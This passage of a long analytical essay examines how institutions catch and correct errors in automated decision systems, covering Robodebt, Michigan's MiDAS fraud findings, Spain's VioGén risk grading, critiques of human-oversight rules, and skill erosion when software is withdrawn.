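Officials in Social Services objected to averaging before the programme existed. In June 2014 Human Services' compliance branch proposed using it widely and wrote that the law did not prevent this, relying on a section that permits averaging only in particular circumstances. In November David Mason, an acting director in Social Services, called the method "flawed" because the law requires earnings to be assessed fortnight by fortnight, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In December the department's lawyers gave similar advice.

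Human Services also had its own evidence about averaging. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), an official digest of the inquiry's findings. The figure does not show how large the differences were, and even a few dollars would count, but it should have worried a department that planned to calculate debts this way without staff.

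In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, passed them to two subordinates with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Another official, Jayson Ryman, drafted a reply. Ryman, Withnell and one of the subordinates later accepted that the reply did not answer the legal point. In his next draft of the brief for the minister, Withnell removed the references to averaging. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging either, and included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

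Two inquiries have judged this episode differently. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that Withnell had acted deliberately to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while they helped prepare the proposal. It also made a finding against a second official, Serena Wilson, over later events. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. It referred no one for prosecution because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

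The warning stopped at the second of the five steps. People had noticed the problem and told the department, but nobody told the ministers who would decide. According to the Royal Commission, officials were under pressure to find savings for the government, felt that they had to "just get it done", and were reluctant to share information with the other department. The software cannot have caused this failure, because nobody had built it yet. But the prospect of automation did make the proposal more attractive, since the predicted savings depended on processing most cases online with little or no staff involvement.

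### Staff warnings and a misled Ombudsman

A 2015 pilot gave managers another chance to notice the problem. Its results implied that at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. But the managers judged success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, and the programme did well on both. Human Services launched the online system in September 2016.

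In January 2017 a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. According to a summary of the worker's complaints, the causes included double-counted income and wrong fees, and staff were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence that the recipient or employer had already supplied. This restriction may be the clearest way the system made errors harder to notice, because the officer handling a case could not use a payslip that disproved the debt even if Centrelink already held it.

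The complaint reached the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, who took less than 15 minutes to dictate a response that did not address incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the worker's claims as "incorrect" while recognising that it needed to add a manual check. The same month Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, that she was being "misled" about averaging. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that Taylor resigned that July.

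Both warnings reached people who could act, so they got past the second step but stopped at the third. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to improve how recipients experienced it, not to reconsider averaging, so this was single-loop learning. It also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the programme, but never took delivery of the firm's critical report. The Royal Commission knew of several people with alleged debts who had died by suicide. It found that some of these deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but none led either department to review how it raised debts.

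In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reopened the question of whether the programme was lawful. Social Services did not mention its 2014 legal advice when it met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. It later handed over that advice with new advice supporting the programme, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to address the earlier concerns. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it. The anti-corruption inquiry found that Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

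The mistaken clearance probably made the rule harder to challenge, because officials could point to an independent investigation. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, officials replied that they used the best available evidence and averaged income only when the recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide better information.

That reply shows how moving the burden of proof to recipients protected the programme from correction. A compliance officer who contacted the student's employer would have learned that the student had earned nothing from July to December. Under Robodebt, when somebody failed to reply, the department learned nothing but raised the debt anyway. The person might have moved house, lost the payslips or been too ill to deal with the letter, but the department counted the case as a completed review and a saving.

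### Tribunal rulings without a change of rule

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions. In its first tier, a member heard the recipient in private, normally without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, and the tribunal usually published its decisions from these hearings.

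Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 first-tier members made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging to prove a debt, and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. He had asked the department to address particular legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend, and its written submissions did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

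The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge Carney's decision and generally found no error of law in the other adverse rulings. The department should then have stopped averaging, but it continued, arguing that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. First-tier rulings bound it only in the case being decided. Disagreement between members would normally be a reason to seek an authoritative answer, but an appeal would probably have produced a published decision. In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole programme.

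Individual recipients therefore got the fourth step, correction, but the rule that had created their debts stayed in place. The department's duties to act fairly in litigation required it to tell tribunal members hearing later cases about Carney's ruling, but it did not. Its secretary did not know about the adverse rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

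Appeals could also correct only a small share of the debts. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, counts more than half a million inaccurate debts. If that figure is right, the 431 rulings covered fewer than one in a thousand of them.

In May 2018 Human Services did refer one adverse ruling to Social Services, which sought advice from an outside law firm. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* describes this referral and the departments' general failure to share legal advice. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

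### The Federal Court and the refunds

The programme ended after recipients went to court. In June 2019 the new minister, Stuart Robert, received a brief on one such challenge, the Masterton case. The brief warned that a defeat would force the government to consider new legislation or different procedures, according to North Coast Voices, a blog that quotes the Royal Commission's report. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. Social Services' lawyers had reached much the same view almost five years earlier.

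In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Late that year the Federal Court found against the practice in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. Recipients had meanwhile started a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. In the tribunal, the department had benefited from being able to drop one person's debt and keep everybody else's, but the class action removed that option.

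Earlier in 2020, the government had announced that it would cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and refund what it had collected. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion as the amount the programme recovered, but this may be the value of the debts written off.) The settlement in November added A$112 million in compensation. Recipients challenged that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. The Royal Commission thus helped reopen a correction that the government had made before anyone knew how much officials had concealed.

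### Changes to the tribunal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which addressed the points where warnings had stopped. It called for better ways for frontline staff to report problems and for managers to respond, a body to audit automated decisions, and systems for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. The government accepted the 56 numbered recommendations in full or in principle. That total excludes an unnumbered recommendation to end the special protection from disclosure given to Cabinet documents, such as the one that had concealed the averaging.

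The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must generally take into account. The tribunal can compel a department to attend. These powers let the tribunal turn a correction in one case into a change of rule. The law that created the tribunal also revives the Administrative Review Council, which monitored how the government made decisions. The government had stopped funding the council in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

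Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on averaging no later than Carney's ruling in March 2017, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle. Carney is less hopeful, arguing in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The evidence from Robodebt supports his caution, because the strongest pressure to keep averaging came from the demand for savings.

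Raising concerns may also still be risky for staff. In July 2026 Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer who says she objected to averaging, sued the government, alleging that she was mistreated for raising concerns and for taking part in the Royal Commission. Her claims have not yet been tested in court.

### Fraud findings by computer in Michigan

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The agency used it to search for fraud in claims going back to 2007. InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency* reports that nobody verified the findings until August 2015.

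People who sued the agency in federal court alleged that the system spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its weeks. If this made a claimant seem to have worked while collecting benefits, they said, the system sent an online questionnaire and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. If they were right, Michigan repeated Robodebt's mistake of averaging income, over a quarter instead of a year. It also made a more serious mistake, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and someone who does not answer a questionnaire may never have seen it.

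State law set the penalty at four times the overpayment, the highest rate in the country, so a person accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000 including repayment. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but did not then review the old ones, which left thousands of people with those findings in place. The invented benefits office did the opposite when it paid the woman but left the faulty software running. Sander Levin, a member of the US Congress from Michigan, pressed for an inquiry, and the state re-examined a first batch of cases with the US Department of Labor. It published the results in December 2016, sixteen months after the automatic findings ended.

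Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases. Reviewers re-examined 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%.

In January 2017 the director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency lost her post, and the agency extended the review to a second batch of cases. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes these as cases that the computer had identified but in which staff later had some involvement and contacted the claimant. By May, halfway through about 28,000 of these cases, reviewers had reversed 44%, according to the Associated Press (2017).

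Cases with staff involvement therefore had a far lower error rate, but part of the difference may come from the claimants. Those whom staff reached could explain themselves, while many whose cases were decided by computer alone may never have seen the questionnaire. An error rate of 44% is still very high for cases that a person had looked at. Some staff may have deferred to the computer's accusation, or done too little to affect the outcome. A sample of fraud findings that staff made without the computer would help separate these explanations, but the state's announcements do not include one.

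A federal lawsuit added pressure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement in February that bound the agency to the practices it had adopted after August 2015.

The agency finished the review in August 2017. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state had examined more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000. All of them concerned people who had not appealed, so reviewing only appealed cases would have missed these errors. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a total of 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. It also puts the share reversed at 85%, but 44,000 out of 62,784 is 70%.

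If those totals include the first batch, reviewers reversed about 57% of the remaining cases, compared with 44% in May. The rate may be higher because the later cases were weaker or because the agency counted them differently.

In August 2017, four years after the first automatic findings and two after the last, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still "in the process of refunding" $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from May of that year, puts refunds at 13% of the reversed cases. Most of the wrongly accused were not due a refund, often because the agency had never collected the penalty, and for them the reversal removed a finding of fraud and a debt. Claims for damages went on much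 longer, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The agency also had a financial reason to leave the findings alone. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Small Business Association of Michigan, reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. No published document shows that this growth delayed the review, but as in Australia, the system's output looked like a financial success while most of it was wrong.

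### Hidden errors and mass correction

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Period of automatic findings | Pilot in 2015, online from 2016, to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| What the person had to disprove | A debt based on averaged income | An accusation of fraud |
| Who forced the correction | Recipients, through the courts | A member of Congress, the US Department of Labor and claimants who sued |
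| Method of correction | Cancelled every debt that used averaging | Reviewed the findings again |
| Extent of correction | About 381,000 people repaid | About 44,000 findings reversed |
| Money returned | A$746 million | $20.8 million |

The Australian departments had evidence of the error despite the automation, including the 2014 comparison, the pilot, the legal advice, the staff complaints and the tribunal's rulings. The officials who knew about the problem concealed it from Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the public by leaving information out of documents, which they could also have done if clerks had run the entire programme.

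The software removed a routine way of catching errors. Under the old practice, a compliance officer who called an employer would have found most false debts before sending a demand. Robodebt ended those calls, and the rule against checking old evidence removed another safeguard. In Michigan's automatic cases, no one reviewed the findings. Correcting a false one then depended on the accused person challenging it, and most did not.

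A uniform rule also made it harder to admit a mistake. An office can concede that a clerk miscalculated one debt and lose little. But once one recipient had shown that averaging could not prove a debt, the same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of others. The 2018 recommendation against appealing was about this danger. The department had also promised the savings, so reconsidering the rule meant reopening the budget.

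But that uniformity made the eventual correction much easier. Once the government accepted that averaging could not prove a debt, it only had to identify and cancel the debts that used averaging, without reconsidering what each of the 381,000 people had earned. This is the best real example so far of the advantage that the name-matching office would have had over twenty clerks who each made different mistakes. Some of the people whose debts the government cancelled had presumably been overpaid, but that seems acceptable when the alternative was to ask everyone for old payslips a second time.

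Correcting Michigan's fraud findings took more work because fraud depends on what the person intended, so no single rule could reverse all the findings. The agency's stored records still helped it list the people who had never appealed, and separate the cases the computer had decided alone, which had the highest error rate, from those in which staff had taken part. Both tasks would have been much harder with paper files spread across local offices.

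Both agencies had the records and the technical means to correct their decisions in bulk, but did so only years later, when outsiders forced them to. Human Services could in principle have listed its averaged debts and stopped collecting them in March 2017, when Carney ruled against the method. Michigan could have started its review in August 2015.

It is harder to say how either institution would have behaved without the software. Human Services had occasionally used averaging before 2015, and its successor, Services Australia, lists a version of the programme with "Manual Intervention" in its name, so staff could apply the same unlawful rule by hand. They would have applied it to far fewer people. But with fewer victims, there might have been no class action, and the old cases of averaging might never have come to light.

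## Spain's VioGén system and rules that require human review

In Australia and Michigan, most wrong decisions were not reopened until someone outside the agency forced a review. Spanish police must reopen some of their decisions on a timetable, whether or not anyone complains. They use a system called VioGén to grade the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Every active case must be reassessed within 90 days, and the most dangerous within 72 hours. VioGén is a good test of whether a timetable can keep an institution revising its judgements even when staff rarely disagree with the software.

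### How VioGén grades a case

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes how it works. When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. These cover, for example, whether the violence or threats have escalated in the past six months and whether she has told the man that she intends to leave. Some answers count for more, such as those indicating that he is jealous or suicidal. The software combines the answers into a risk level, which until 2025 was negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. A woman at extreme risk could get police protection around the clock, while one at low risk mostly got follow-up calls.

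Spain's Secretariat of State for Security set out the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). An officer may raise the computed risk level because of evidence that the form does not cover, but may not lower it, so a score that is too high stands until the next assessment. The software does not use machine learning, and its cut-off points stay fixed as cases accumulate.

Police reassess the risk with a second form when there has been no new violence. They must also complete it when they learn something that could affect the risk, or when a judge or prosecutor asks. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaks a court order, police start again with the first form.

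| Risk level | Next reassessment due within |
|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours |
| High | 7 days |
| Medium | 30 days |
| Low, with a court order in force | 60 days |
| Low, with no court order | 90 days |

These intervals apply after the first reassessment, which is due within 15 days for women graded medium or above and for those graded low who obtain a court order. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each. The average includes assessments of new complaints, but it suggests that police routinely reassess cases.

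### What the 95% figure means

Spanish officials told the Times that officers accept the risk level that VioGén computes about 95% of the time. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, traces the figure to a 2014 study, so all three sources may rest on one count that is more than ten years old.

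The 95% acceptance rate could have causes other than blind deference. Officers cannot lower a risk level, so they leave the score unchanged when it is too high as well as when it is right. They also influence the score before they see it by deciding how to answer each question. An officer who fears for a woman can answer "yes" when in doubt.

Under the same arrangement, mistakes can enter through the answers to the questionnaire. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with it, and police often ask the questions while a woman is in shock. If she leaves something out and the officer accepts the resulting risk level, the software provides no information that could reveal the omission.

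### How accurate the grades are

According to the ministry, about 8% of women whose risk was graded negligible and 14% of those whose risk was graded low later reported further harm. The difference suggests that the grades have some predictive value, although "negligible" is a poor label for an 8% risk.

Killings are harder to interpret. Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed, about 0.03% of all those assessed. Another 743 women killed by partners had never entered the system. The ministry would not disclose the 247 women's risk grades, so the Times used judicial reports on 98 such killings. VioGén had graded 55 of those women as negligible or low risk.

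VioGén seems to sort women by risk, although 56% of the killings that the Times could check were of women graded below medium, the group that got the least protection. That group made up 83% of active cases in 2024. If that share was typical, women graded medium or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others. Eticas puts the share of women graded medium or above at only 3%, which would make the gap much wider. The difference in danger was probably larger than the difference in killings, because the higher grades bring patrols that presumably prevent some killings.

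The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. The point about different partners is fair. The point about timing is weaker because the system schedules reassessments, and a year is long enough for at least four. Either the later assessments also missed the danger or police had closed the case.

The ministry also credits VioGén with cutting repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. This comparison has no control group, and the share would also have fallen if more women had begun to report less serious violence. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on VioGén, said that investigations before it were "based on the experience of the policeman". No figures show how often those officers went back to a case, so there is no baseline for judging VioGén's effect on revision.

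Even the official count of repeat attacks can hide errors, because it includes only women who return to the police. In a poster based on data from 2015 to 2021, Martínez, García and colleagues found that women born abroad were heavily over-represented among those killed after an earlier complaint. They suspect that VioGén underestimates the danger these women face because they go back to the police less often. If so, adjusting the form to fit the recorded repeat attacks would build in the same mistake.

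### Women whose risk VioGén graded too low

In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén graded her risk negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later her husband killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately.

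Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022. She was tired and wanted to end her interview with the police, and her neighbours said nobody had questioned them. VioGén graded her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

Both women died within the 90 days that police then had for a follow-up assessment. A scheduled reassessment can correct a wrong grade only if the woman is safe until then, and the length of the wait depends on the grade being checked. Escarraman's case shows how the error can compound. Under the present rules, a woman whose low score leads a judge to refuse an order is also in the group that waits longest for reassessment. Spain could end the longer wait by giving every woman an early second assessment, as it already does for most women outside that group.

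Hemid got a restraining order a few days after the attack, but relatives said her husband moved to within 500 metres of her and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said that when he appealed to her lawyer, he was told the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". If this is accurate, the score did more harm than any missed override, because somebody treated it as a reason not to reopen the case despite new evidence.

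VioGén repeatedly graded the risk to one survivor, whom the Times calls Luz, as low after attacks because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell officers everything, and she knew some of them personally. Repeating the questions did not correct the grade while she was answering the same police. Her level rose to extreme only after she began working with a lawyer who specialised in such cases.

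### What changed in 2025

The new platform, VioGén-2, dates from October 2024 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The protocol for using it took effect on 30 June 2025 and merged six earlier instructions. It abolished the "negligible" risk level, partly because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks.

For a woman with no court order, this did not shorten the wait for a review. According to Spain's Ministry of Equality, police already reviewed negligible cases every three months, and they must now review low cases without an order within 90 days. But it did improve protection. A woman graded negligible was normally entitled to the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, while every level now carries compulsory measures.

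Several other provisions of the protocol make it easier to correct a grade that is too low:

- Officers must tell the woman her level and the main reasons for it, and keep a record that they did so. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had known their score. A woman who knows it can object, and she often has the best evidence.
- Police report a reassessment to the court if the level has gone up, so a judge who relied on a low score learns that it has changed.
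- Before closing a case that was recently graded medium or above, police must supervise it for at least three months, reassess it as low and, if possible, interview the woman.
- After a killing, a specialist unit adds a report on the case to the system, which gives the ministry material for changing the form.

The protocol also requires police to wait at least seven days before the first reassessment when a case has warning signs of lethal violence and a medium or high grade, so that the grade does not drop sharply while the woman is still in danger. The system continues to display any such warning from an earlier assessment. Reassessment can remove a correct judgement as well as a wrong one, and a count of changed grades would not distinguish the two.

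### Whether a timetable is enough

VioGén's review timetable partly makes up for the failure of overrides. Police look at a case again even if nobody has noticed or reported an error, and an officer can change the result by entering new facts, without having to contradict the software. This is an advantage over the Minab target record, which had no such deadline, as far as the public accounts show.

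But a reassessment is only as good as the new information that goes into it. According to the protocol, the quality of the first assessment largely determines the later ones. Officers may also be too busy to start afresh, and could easily repeat the previous answers. A police union told the Times that some officers are responsible for more than 100 women. For an officer with 83 low-risk and 17 medium-risk cases, the timetable requires between 1.5 and two reassessments a day, including weekends, on top of new complaints. The number of cases under police follow-up rose 22.3% in 2024 to 101,962, according to *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* in El Periódico de Ceuta.

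Judging whether scheduled reassessment works would require knowing how many wrong low grades police raised before another attack, and how many correct high grades they lowered before one. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) notes that the level of an active case changes over time, but this does not establish either figure. According to the Times, the ministry has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and has refused an outside audit. The case for scheduled reassessment therefore rests on its strong design, with little evidence of results. That case does not depend on the algorithm, since a police force could set the same reassessment dates for cases that officers had graded themselves.

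### Green's case against human oversight

Most laws on government algorithms rely on human involvement when a decision is made. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

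Green argues that people cannot do the job that human-review rules give them. An institution can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion does not help much if people are bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often override risk scores to detain more people. Explanations of an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green sees the underlying problem as governments adopting an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions.

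Under some European guidance, a decision counts as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. Officers accept VioGén's risk ratings 95% of the time, so the system might fail that test. But Green's evidence suggests that pressing officers to disagree more often would not solve the problem, because people tend to override software in the wrong cases.

Many of the policies also let people request human review after an automated decision. Green objects that this puts the burden of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed. Most of the people Michigan wrongly accused never appealed, which supports his objection.

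His other main objection is that human oversight makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, made a similar complaint about VioGén to the Times, saying that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame human error when it fails.

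Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get public approval. The agency would then have to keep monitoring how staff use it.

### The EU's rule and the military declaration

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national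 law can exempt police and border authorities from this check.

An officer can know about automation bias and still accept every score. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it will be hard to enforce. Article 14 of the Act also does not require anyone to revisit a decision later.

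The rule does not yet apply to the systems most relevant here. It was due to cover the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in law enforcement, from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed this to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if somebody substantially modifies them, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use an existing tool for almost four more years before Article 14 applies to it. The Act may never apply to VioGén, because a fixed questionnaire without machine learning may not count as an AI system.

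Armies have hoped to reduce automation bias through training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to the bias. Green cites research showing that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. Training the officer at the screen would also have done little to correct the Minab record, which had been wrong for years. A rule against striking any site that no one had recently rechecked would have addressed the error more directly, provided that commanders could not waive it as they waived the alerts.

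### The best reply to Green

Green concedes that the limit of what human oversight can achieve is an open empirical question. He cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Agudo recommends the same order for VioGén.

A stronger reply is that reviewers can correct the software without predicting better than it does, if they have information it lacks. Allegheny's screeners caught many wrong scores because they could see family records that the software had missed, and Green acknowledges that result as an exception. In VioGén's reassessments, the officer likewise has to find out whether the husband has moved closer or broken the order, not judge whether a formula weighted jealousy correctly. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so most of his evidence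 does not count against a review weeks later.

Extra knowledge does not guarantee better decisions. Kentucky's judges also knew things about defendants that the risk score left out, and their overrides still undid much of the reform. Reassessment probably works better when the reviewer has to gather a specific new fact than when she can reweigh the old ones.

Green also answers replies of this kind by arguing that better oversight would make it harder to oppose using a tool at all. The Spanish government's reaction to criticism somewhat supports this argument. After former partners killed three women within 24 hours in 2024, including one whom VioGén had rated low risk, the interior minister said he still had "absolute confidence" in the system. But without VioGén, police in Seville would still have to rank cases somehow, because they receive about 20 new ones a day and cannot guard every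 woman.

The timetable and Green's proposal could work together, since his rules mainly govern whether an agency may adopt a tool, while the timetable requires the agency to revisit decisions it makes with the tool. Spain has the timetable but lacks the outside scrutiny Green proposes. Under Green's rules, the ministry would have had to publish evidence that officers can correct VioGén's grades before relying on officers to do so.

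## What staff and organisations can still do when the aid is removed

Spanish police who reassess a case still have the VioGén form to guide them. But an institution that has come to doubt its software has to reassess its old cases without it, and by then its staff may have gone years without deciding a case unaided.

### An accounting firm that dropped its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of an organisation in this position. The study is of a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, called AccComp in the paper. One of the firm's jobs is to account for its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. Tax law and accounting practice can spread that loss over the years differently. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes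 off €10,000 a year in its books, but a quarter of the remaining value each year in its tax return. After two years it has written off €20,000 in its books and €43,750 for tax. The accountant has to keep track of the €23,750 difference, because a mismatch that builds up for years is hard to trace.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. They entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, so the program was formally a decision aid, but they came to submit its output without checking it. Errors had been frequent before the firm bought the program, but afterwards the tax office hardly needed to contact the firm.

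In 2015 managers replaced the program with a single accounting system for the whole firm, which had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old program. Some months later the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had been recording the difference between the two kinds of depreciation, because the accountants had not known that the old program did it for them. AccComp had to call in consultants from that program's vendor to work out the missing amounts. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures from then on.

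The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant answered that they came from the program's report. An accountant in that position cannot defend or correct an old figure, because she has no other way to work out the right one.

### Why the loss stayed hidden

As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant its designated expert, responsible for attending outside training and passing on changes in the law. The program could also display the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened those explanations. One recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already took care of the rules. Managers encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and they never tested anyone's knowledge. The designated expert disliked the decision to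 drop the program and left soon afterwards.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. In the first, the software lightens the accountant's work, so she pays less attention to what it is doing, to changes in the law and to the finished report. Her skill declines, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the software more necessary. In the second, managers see good results and therefore no reason to enforce training. Neither loop produces a visible error while the software keeps working. The explanations may even have made things worse, because knowing they were available reassured people who never read them.

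One of the accountants had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience of fixed assets, but two others had joined at about the time the program arrived and never learned the harder parts of the work. An institution with many recruits like these two cannot rely on a refresher course, because they never had the skills it would refresh.

The accountants recovered by studying old client files that they could still open in the retired program, and by working backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had calculated. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, and consulted colleagues in other departments. AccComp made outside training compulsory and had staff write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm then looked for ways to automate the repetitive parts again, but expected each team to know the work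 without depending on its leader.

This evidence is limited because only four interviewees had experienced the loss directly, they were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. They had also asked for the automation to come back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. A poor handover may have caused part of the trouble. A list of everything the old program did would have prevented the missing entries, even if the accountants had needed help to calculate them. Still, the errors were real, and the tax office and the clients found them.

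### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medical researchers have directly measured how people perform without an aid they have grown used to. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

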